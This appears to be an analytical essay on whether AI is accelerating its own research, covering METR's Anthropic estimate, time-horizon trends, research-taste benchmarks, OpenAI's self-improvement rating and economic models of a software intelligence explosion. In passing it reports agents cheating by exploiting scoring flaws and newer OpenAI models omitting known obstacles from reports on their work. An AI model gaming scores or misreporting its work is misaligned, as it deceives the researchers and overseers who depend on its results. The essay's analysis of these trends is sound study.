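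The doubling is itself a reason for doubt, because METR's line shows no matching change in how fast Anthropic improved its models during those months. The effect may be delayed, since new research tools affect the next model and not the current one, and METR does mention signs that some growth rates have risen further recently. Even so, self-reported uplift can evidently change a lot with little immediate change in the pace of improvement.

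One problem with these estimates is that AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher used to run two experiments a week and now runs ten. Without AI, the ten would have taken five weeks, so she might call herself five times as productive. But she used to consider the eight extra experiments not worth the time. If each is worth a quarter as much as each of the original two, the value of her week's work has only doubled.

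METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of the work ranged from only 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI. When asked the same question about each date, respondents put the value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. By these estimates, the added value (the multiple minus one) doubled about every seven months over the past year but would take well over a year to double again. These workers therefore expect growth to slow, whereas the one-year path requires it to continue at the same rate or speed up.

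People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In METR's first randomised trial, in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later study, which measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably understated the benefit because of who chose to take part. Today's agents are far better than the tools in either study, so we can't infer the current uplift at Anthropic from either result. But the first trial showed that users can be wrong about whether AI helps at all, so a poll result of 12 needs support from other evidence.

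The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers merge provides some evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. The amount per person was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024, began rising in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in merged code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

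Kwa converted the same eightfold figure into an uplift of more than 2 for researchers under every model he tried. A simple, standard economic model shows why the uplift is so much smaller than 8. It assumes that research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, that researchers split their time between the two in fixed shares, and that each additional line of code helps less than the one before. If coding takes a third of the time, 8 times as much code multiplies research output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If coding takes half the time, the multiplier is the square root of 8, about 2.8.

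These results depend on Kwa's assumption that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same job, the useful increase is only fourfold, and the two results fall to about 1.6 and 2. Kwa also notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

Even a correct estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers doesn't measure how much it speeds up the company as a whole. Cotra's earlier calculation showed that a tenfold uplift for researchers is compatible with a doubling of the overall pace, so METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't prove that the staff were exaggerating. That figure would also be compatible with a much smaller uplift if hiring or new methods caused more of the acceleration than METR believes.

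### Reasoning models, a slow baseline and tuned benchmarks

Data on the whole industry also show the acceleration that came with reasoning models in 2024, before AI agents could have caused it. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing about 40% faster that October.

An apparent acceleration like this could just reflect the choice of curve, so Epoch AI tested it more carefully in April 2026. It fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. So even a real near-doubling on a capabilities index isn't enough to show that AI is doing the research.

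METR's baseline may understate Anthropic's normal pace. It starts in March 2024, a month before the break in Epoch AI's index, and Anthropic then improved comparatively slowly while the best models across the industry improved at the new, faster rate. According to nostalgebraist, this was because Anthropic benefited from reasoning models late. A slow baseline makes the later acceleration look larger. If Anthropic's normal pace was a quarter higher than METR's baseline, for example, the 1.9 would become about 1.5.

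METR lists tuning to benchmarks among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. The AECI covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, which are also the tasks reinforcement learning works best on. If Anthropic trained its recent models on more exercises that resemble the tests, their scores would rise faster than their usefulness in research. But METR also says that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. And one of its explanations for the all-developer figure of 1.4 was that Anthropic tunes its models less than other companies do.

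dprkay suggests a problem with the index itself. Benchmark designers respond to new models by writing harder tests, and companies respond to new tests in how they train their models. This might make scores tend to form straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like. If so, the AECI could hide a gradual acceleration, and a bend in the line could partly reflect a change in the tests.

The slow baseline is the most convincing of these objections because Epoch AI's data on the industry outside Anthropic supports it. Accounting for it makes the estimated acceleration smaller but doesn't eliminate it. The evidence for tuning is more mixed. Neither objection explains why Anthropic's researchers now try ideas they would once have skipped.

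### What one company shows about the others

The trend for the whole industry can differ from the trend for one company even when nobody's research has changed. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, overall growth rose towards 10-fold, though neither company had to speed up.

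Anthropic's progress on capabilities may have sped up because it was catching up with methods its competitors already used, while the industry's best models kept improving at their previous rate. METR's figure of 1.9 therefore shouldn't be applied to OpenAI or Google without separate evidence.

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about how its staff use AI, a gap Naam complains about. By dprkay's reading of one OpenAI chart, the daily value of the tokens used by a researcher at the 90th percentile roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. So heavy use of AI isn't unique to Anthropic. But spending measures only how much help researchers ask for, and OpenAI's data on long research tasks show slower gains than the benchmarks suggest.

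Public benchmarks might not show whether another company had accelerated. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, argues that even Anthropic's acceleration is visible only if its unreleased models are included. This weakens Tadepalli's argument based on Google's new Gemini models, since Google's best internal model may be ahead of anything it has released. It also means nobody outside Google can claim to have seen an acceleration there.

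More information could become public without another investigation. Zvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report on Anthropic and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then see the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed. Those estimates are more direct evidence of AI's share of the acceleration than another analysis of the same benchmark scores would be.

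## Whether AI agents can do research without people

METR found that AI at Anthropic mainly assists people, so the company's faster pace doesn't show that agents could do research without them. Agents working alone would have to keep a project going for days or weeks, avoid mistakes that ruin the result, and decide what is worth working on. The evidence that they can is strongest for long stretches of engineering work and much weaker for judgement. The best model scored higher than human experts on a judgement benchmark from October 2026, but agents in an earlier experiment with open-ended questions produced two papers that reviewers clearly rejected.

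### Working for long stretches

METR measures a model's time horizon by testing it on tasks, mostly in software, and fitting a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Task length means the time a human would take, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon may finish a 12-hour task in one hour, or fail it in ten minutes.

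| Model | Released or tested | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours |

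The values up to Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, so Opus 4.5 scores higher here than in METR's December figures. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon rose about twelvefold in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, doubling roughly every three months.

METR estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series since 2019. In May, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours in March 2026. At 89 days per doubling, that would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in August 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) in mid-2028. At 4.2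 months per doubling, it would reach them in spring 2028 and mid-2029. In April, Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year, so the two doubling times put his milestone about a year apart.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them take people longer than that. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change that estimate a lot. The "at least 16 hours" result for Mythos Preview therefore reflects the limits of the test as much as the model's ability. If the trend sped up or slowed down after the spring of 2026, METR's chart could easily have missed it.

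There is more direct evidence that agents can keep going. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 a research question each, six days, $3,000 in model credits, and chips for experiments. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, one agent found the problem and fixed it. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

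People did step in three times. They patched a bug in the software that ran the agents, gave them an extra day, and asked for a more readable rewrite. None of this was help with the research. The agents could work for six days, but they didn't really know how to use the time. Before they got the extra day, they had declared their papers finished even though the papers failed the agents' own review, and both agents ended with more than half of their model credits unspent.

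### Working reliably

Karpathy worried about small errors compounding, which happens even in a project of 20 dependent steps. If mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of such projects (0.95^20), and at 99% per step it completes 82%. It would need about 99.7% per step to complete 95% of them.

Error correction changes this calculation a great deal. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time but notices and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 1% of steps stay wrong, and its success rate on the whole task rises from 36% to 82% even though its first attempts are no better.

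When code fails, an agent has a chance to repair its mistake, but other steps in research produce no error message. Say that 18 of the 20 steps are coding, and the agent repairs 95% of its coding mistakes. The other two steps are choosing a fair comparison and interpreting the result, each of which it gets right 80% of the time, with no warning when it's wrong. It then completes about 61% of projects. Perfect coding would raise this only to 64%, while getting each of the two judgements right 95% of the time would raise it to 86%. This is one way coding ability could keep improving quickly while the need for people hardly changes.

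The gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons suggests that chance alone doesn't explain agents' failures. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). The ratio was less than a tenth in METR's December figures for Opus 4.5, and at most a fifth for Mythos Preview. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty for AI, so a model handles some long tasks dependably and fails some short ones almost every time. Running the agent again can help when it failed by chance, but it won't help with a task the agent can't do.

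Cheating makes reliability harder to measure. An agent cheats when it gets a good score in a way the task doesn't allow, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranges from 11 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scores runs in which the model cheated, and METR considers neither figure robust. The range covers more than four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. The low figure seems more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent alone with a project, because a result obtained by cheating is useless to the researcher and may be worse than no result if nobody notices the cheating.

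Kirgis and colleagues looked for hidden or misrepresented results and found no significant cases. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them. But OpenAI's newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A person relying on an agent's report can't correct for a failed experiment if the report says it went smoothly.

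OpenAI's data from its own research are the best available check on the benchmarks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Even if every task eventually succeeded, agents finished fewer than half of the tasks in that range without help. Their 50% horizon for unaided work on these tasks must therefore have been under eight hours, several months after METR measured at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview and at least 11 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

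The two figures measure slightly different things, because benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and real requests don't. A new human employee would need some of the same help with real requests. But in fully agentic research, nobody would be there to supply the missing context, so OpenAI's figure is more relevant.

OpenAI also publishes a chart of how well its agents do on real research tasks, which Naam read in September as roughly flat. If researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better, the success rate may stay the same while the agents do more of the work. This might explain a good part of the gap, but it can't be assumed, and the chart is still some of the strongest evidence against extending METR's trend to research at an AI company.

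### Choosing experiments

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure one part of research taste, the choice of experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them unpublished so that no model could have seen the answers. The model being tested plans experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, so a model can't do well just by being a better programmer.

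Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for training AI. The main score is a compute multiplier. If the best human attempt needed all 40 hours to reach its final result and a model matched it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and paid them to read up on the subject first. The experts worked with the same coding agent and the same limits, but had no AI help with planning or interpretation.

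Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, which means it needed about 17 hours where the best expert needed 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may not have beaten the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as one by a human, which suggests that a company could get more out of the model by spending as much on it as on a human.

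Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The recent estimate is based on a period long enough for only about three doublings, and a few models determine the slope. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Model, in what they call a naive substitution, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

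Progress in final scores, however, has not accelerated. These scores measure how good a model's best solution is, regardless of the computing power used, and they double every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true if extra computing power brings diminishing gains. Suppose an expert scores 1 and each doubling of computing power adds 0.1. A model with a multiplier of 2 would then score 1.1, and a model with a multiplier of 8 would score 1.3, which is only 30% better than the expert even though the model is eight times as efficient.

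Which trend matters more depends on what holds research back. If a company knows many ways to improve its models but has too few chips to test them, the multiplier is the right measure, because it works like having more chips. If it needs a better idea than any it has, faster progress towards a result an expert would have reached anyway doesn't help much.

Unlike much research, TasteVal also gives models a score after every experiment, so a bad approach becomes clear within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback on purpose and say that this may overstate progress. TasteVal doesn't test whether a model would pick a problem worth solving, because every attempt starts with a fixed problem.

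### Answering an open question

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had no such score. Their questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

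They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They complained about judgement and writing, not broken code. The agent with the question about tables tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches but settled on one after about five hours, as soon as it saw some positive results.

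The agents went wrong after forming their initial hypotheses, which both graders said resembled their own early approaches. The agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. The human researchers had started from similar ideas and spent months on the same questions.

This is also a failure of error correction, even though reviewers warned the agents. Each agent could send its paper to another AI instance for review, and over about 15 rounds these reviewers never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the same objections as the human graders later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed better data or another method. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they noticed many of their mistakes but fixed few of the important ones.

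Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use their verdicts to train better research agents. The experiment can't show that AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the same questions themselves. So I would not put much weight on the exact scores, but grader bias doesn't explain why an agent abandoned its exploration after five of the planned 42 hours. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software produced nearly all the same failures.

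The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5, which beat the experts on TasteVal, and if experimental taste does double every three months, a result from the summer is weaker evidence about agents in December. But nobody has yet shown that the newer models do better on open questions. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the experiment with more papers and stronger models.

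It is also unclear how closely an AI company's work resembles a conference paper. A paper has to be original and explain something, while a company may be satisfied with a change that improves its model even if nobody understands why. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the research at leading companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. If most of it consists of improving a known score, TasteVal is the better guide to when agents could take over.

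### Choosing the question

Even Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents the research questions. The benchmark that comes closest to testing whether agents can choose good questions themselves is TASTE, which Anthropic published in August 2026 (it is unrelated to TasteVal). For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, a model predicts which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time when it could reason at length, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time.

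So the model is about a third of the way from guessing to matching a human colleague. But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, who often disagree about proposals, and a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points for it. Chan and colleagues cite work that used actual outcomes, in which AI beat human experts at predicting which ideas would succeed. AI may therefore be better at recognising ideas that work than TASTE suggests.

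Choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than setting a research agenda. The head of a research programme has to come up with the options, notice when a question has stopped being useful, and decide how much computing power to give a promising but unproven direction. No benchmark described here tests these skills, and one would be hard to build because it can take a year to find out whether a choice was good.

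### What OpenAI claims for its own systems

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurement itself. The claim fits the other evidence fairly well, since it covers the length of tasks and some reliability but leaves the choice of work to people. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities. The company also wrote that month that "fully autonomous RSI" (recursive self-improvement) "is not happening today", according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

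Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it gave a higher risk rating for self-improvement than any model it had released before. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the release to 17 November 2026. The system card, as quoted by Zvi, rates Astra High for AI self-improvement and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) also reports the rating. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had said that none of the three models in that family reached High. OpenAI calls Astra the first model at that level it has deployed externally, so an unreleased model may have reached it earlier.

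A model can reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement while still working as an assistant to human researchers. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, sets that threshold at roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The framework tracks self-improvement alongside biological and chemical risks and cybersecurity, partly because self-improvement could make AI harder for people to control. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and that a model with one needs sufficient safeguards before release.

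The level above, Critical, is the one that corresponds to research without people. The 2025 rules define it as fully automated AI research. Either a superhuman research agent would qualify, or several months of progress at five times the 2024 rate. OpenAI has not said that Astra reaches this level. (It announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so the wording behind the November rating may differ.)

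The tests behind the rating also provide little evidence about independent judgement. According to the card, a model has to find out why an OpenAI experiment failed, write faster code for a chip, train a small language model more quickly, improve an already trained one, and compete in machine-learning contests. Somebody else chose the goal of each task, and there is a way to check the answer. Zvi notes a huge jump on the test of training speed. He thinks the tests are too narrow to give a great picture but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model.

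### Which requirement is furthest off

Choosing what to work on is the requirement furthest from being met. Agents can already sustain days of engineering, and they become more reliable as they get better at catching mistakes, at least where mistakes are visible. But no one has shown that an agent can choose problems as well as a good researcher, and there is hardly any way to measure this ability.

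Forecasters who expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year can answer that running many more experiments makes up for poor choices. If the TasteVal trend continued to the end of 2027, the best model would need about 1/75 of the computing power that an expert needs, or about 1/19 at the slow end of the estimated range. A company with such a model could try dozens of directions with the computing power an expert would need for one, and keep whichever worked. This argument is strong for directions that a small experiment can test, but weaker for ideas that can only be tested in a large training run, because even a very efficient researcher gets few attempts at those.

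On the three-year path, judgement is the last part of research that agents learn, and they learn it slowly. Final scores on TasteVal, which double every 14.6 months, and the amount of help OpenAI's agents still needed on tasks of one working day both fit this view better than the compute multiplier does. Companies would have until 2028 or 2029 to train agents on longer projects and find out whether AI reviewers are accurate enough to use in that training. Agents' judgement could improve without a breakthrough, but it would have to improve faster on real projects than OpenAI's chart has shown so far.

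People who expect a longer wait see the missing measurement as a warning, because AI has improved fastest where results can be checked quickly and reliably, and the value of a research direction can't be. They see the skill in TasteVal as another that was always going to improve quickly, so it is little evidence about the other skills research requires. Giving current agents more unpublished research questions, and eventually letting them pick their own, would test that claim better. If the researchers who know those subjects best began accepting the agents' papers, the case for a longer wait would lose one of its main supports.

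## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier

If AI took over all of a company's research, progress could speed up, hold steady or slow down. Each improvement would add research labour, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find. Several researchers have fitted an equation from economics to this problem. Most of their results concern the period after full automation, so they are better evidence about takeoff than about when a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives. But they also show how far a one-year forecast can rely on AI speeding up its own development.

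### The growth equation

Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from each chip, and let *R* be the research effort that goes into raising it. Apart from a constant that sets the units, efficiency grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

Ord traces this form to the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so with λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the percentage growth rate that the same effort produces by about 30%.

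The ratio *r* = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. While people do the research, a company can keep *R* growing only by hiring. When AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *R* doubles whenever *A* does. Substituting *A* for *R* makes the percentage growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β), which rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if *r* is above 1.

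Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| With λ = 0.6 | *r* = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | *r* = 1 (β = 0.6) | *r* = 0.8 (β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the second doubling | 5.6 months | 6 months | 6.7 months |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.2 months | 6 months | 15.3 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |
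| Doublings in the first year | 2.1 | 2 | 1.9 |
| Doublings in the first three years | 7.4 | 6 | 4.9 |

The three cases differ little after one year but a lot after three, so a loop just above the threshold doesn't by itself give a one-year path. Even a much stronger loop wouldn't be enough from this starting point. To fit ten doublings into a year, each would have to take half as long as the last, so λ would have to exceed β by 1. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, and β is positive if ideas get harder to find at all, so under those assumptions the difference is less than 1.

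### What a sudden jump in effort adds

If research effort jumps when AI takes over, the whole schedule gets shorter. With λ = 0.6, a 32-fold jump in effort makes progress 8 times as fast, so the first doubling takes about three weeks instead of six months, and later doublings shorten by the same factor.

| Speed-up at full automation | Ten doublings at *r* = 1.2 | At *r* = 1 | At *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
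| None | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |
| 2 times | 22 months | 30 months | 50 months |
| 8 times | 5.6 months | 7.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 32 times | 1.4 months | 1.9 months | 3.1 months |

With an eightfold speed-up, even a loop that is slowing down completes ten doublings in about a year. Over a period that short, the size of the speed-up matters more than whether *r* is slightly above or below 1.

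In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) consider AI that can replace each of a company's researchers with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their simple economic model, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast, because copies duplicate each other's work and all of them need chips for experiments. The extra copies account for a factor of 2.8 and the extra speed for 5.5.

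Five AI researchers gave estimates for the same case. Their direct answers imply a tenfold speed-up of software progress. When they estimated the separate sources of the gain, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the total was a 28-fold speed-up. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have made some of the easy improvements by then.

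Part of this jump may have happened already. The median of 8 is relative to the pace of progress in 2020–2024, and the AI Futures Project's multiplier for Anthropic implies that software progress is already about twice that fast. If that multiplier is right, reaching 8 would take roughly another fourfold increase. A gradual speed-up favors the one-year path more than a sudden jump at the end would, because it shortens the time needed to reach a SAR.

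Davidson and Houlden's imagined system is less capable than the SAR in *AI 2027*, and they think it is closer to that scenario's superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from that coder to a SAR would take four years of human work. At 8 times the speed, this would take six months, so a SAR by the end of 2027 would require the coder by about the middle of that year.

### Where the estimates of *r* come from

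Davidson and Houlden start with data on computer vision, where the number of researchers and the efficiency of training are both fairly well known. They then make several adjustments so that the result applies to a company whose AI does all the research on fixed hardware.

| Step | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers. | 1.4 |
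| More efficient training also makes models more capable. | 2.8 |
| Work after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, brings further gains. | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing. | 3 |
| Researchers stop getting larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries. | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits. | 1.2 |

The final value depends heavily on adjustments that nobody can measure well. The second row doubles the estimate, based on toy experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. Without that row, the final value would be about 0.6. If growing hardware hadn't made past discoveries easier, it would be about 2.1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both values.

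Their median also implies slower acceleration than the earlier example, even though *r* is 1.2 in both. In their model, only the labour part of research effort grows, which has the same effect as using λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings would take 52 months instead of 45.

Other estimates are also near the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares its own estimates with three earlier sets. One is by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argued in 2025 that full automation could lead to a software intelligence explosion, an acceleration driven by better software alone. Another is by Ege Erdil and two co-authors, who studied chess programs. The third is by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in an article for Epoch AI.

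| Estimate | Data | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and co-authors (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency at a fixed level of performance | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with the adjustments above | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
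| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Doubling times in several areas of software | none given | 1–4 |

The figure for language models is the most relevant and the most favourable to an explosion. But even with an *r* of 1.89, ten doublings would take 29 months if λ = 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. None of the central estimates implies that ordinary progress would lead to a one-year takeoff without a jump in effort.

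### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times, varying the jump, the value of *r*, the benefit of parallel work and the distance to the limits of software. They held computing power constant.

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
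| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These chances count from full automation, whether that comes in 2027 or 2029, so the 60% chance of three years of progress is not a forecast for 2027. A "year of progress" here includes recent gains from both chips and software. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of these gains to software, so software alone would need six years' worth of its own progress to equal three years overall.

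At the median settings, most of the compression comes from the initial jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, so six years of progress is 24 doublings. In their equations, these would take nine months at a constant 8 times the old speed, and about ten months with the feedback loop included. The loop adds time because *r* starts at 1.2 but drops below 1 after seven or eight doublings as software approaches its limits, and the slowdown then outweighs the early acceleration. The result of about 60% is therefore better evidence for a large initial jump than for sustained acceleration.

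The distance to those limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person learns using about 10^24 computations over 30 years, while training the first fully automated AI researcher might take 10^28. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore make training roughly 10,000 times as efficient, though this estimate is very uncertain. They then guess how far software could surpass human learning, for instance through better data or copies that directly share what they learn. In total, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold gains, although the largest gain Epoch AI has documented was about a hundredfold over three years.

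Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one tenfold gain, which Davidson and Houlden would count as about one year of overall progress. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that progress in *AI 2027* is faster than in about 80% of their simulations. A forecaster could accept their model and expect a SAR in 2027, but the model would give little support for expecting superintelligence a few months later.

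### How strong the loop is now

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more chips or people. In September, before METR's report on Anthropic, they concluded from a rough calculation that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for this but appeared to be getting stronger.

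The calculation starts with Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of inputs has produced roughly one doubling of efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 4.5 points must at least double the company's research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

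The actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic staff reported an uplift of 4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose effect on engineers' productivity in early 2025 was not clearly above zero. Going from an uplift of 1 to 4 over 16 points means an increase of about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research only about 1.5 times as productive, but the loop needs it to become twice as productive. This shortfall is much smaller than in Naam's estimate, which is that the loop needs to be 5–10 times stronger.

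The true figure could be lower still. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift of 4 is very likely an overestimate, and an uplift for researchers raises total research output by less than the uplift itself.

Their threshold is as uncertain as their estimate of the loop. They assume that software efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold growth that counts all sources of software progress. With tenfold growth and the same research inputs, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% is enough. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, each improvement takes more effort than the calculation assumes.

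An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change, such as the doubling of Anthropic staff's self-reported uplift between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. At 15% per point, productivity doubles in five points, so if the newer model is less than five points ahead of Mythos 5, the staff's estimates would put the loop above the threshold. Those polls are weak evidence, so they justify repeating Cunningham and colleagues' calculation with better data, but not reversing its conclusion.

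As with Naam's figure, a loop below the threshold doesn't rule out a SAR in 2027. Revenue creates a second loop, because better models earn or attract more money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their estimate because they expect large economic loops to work more slowly. The revenue loop could matter more on the three-year path, when companies have time to build what they've paid for.

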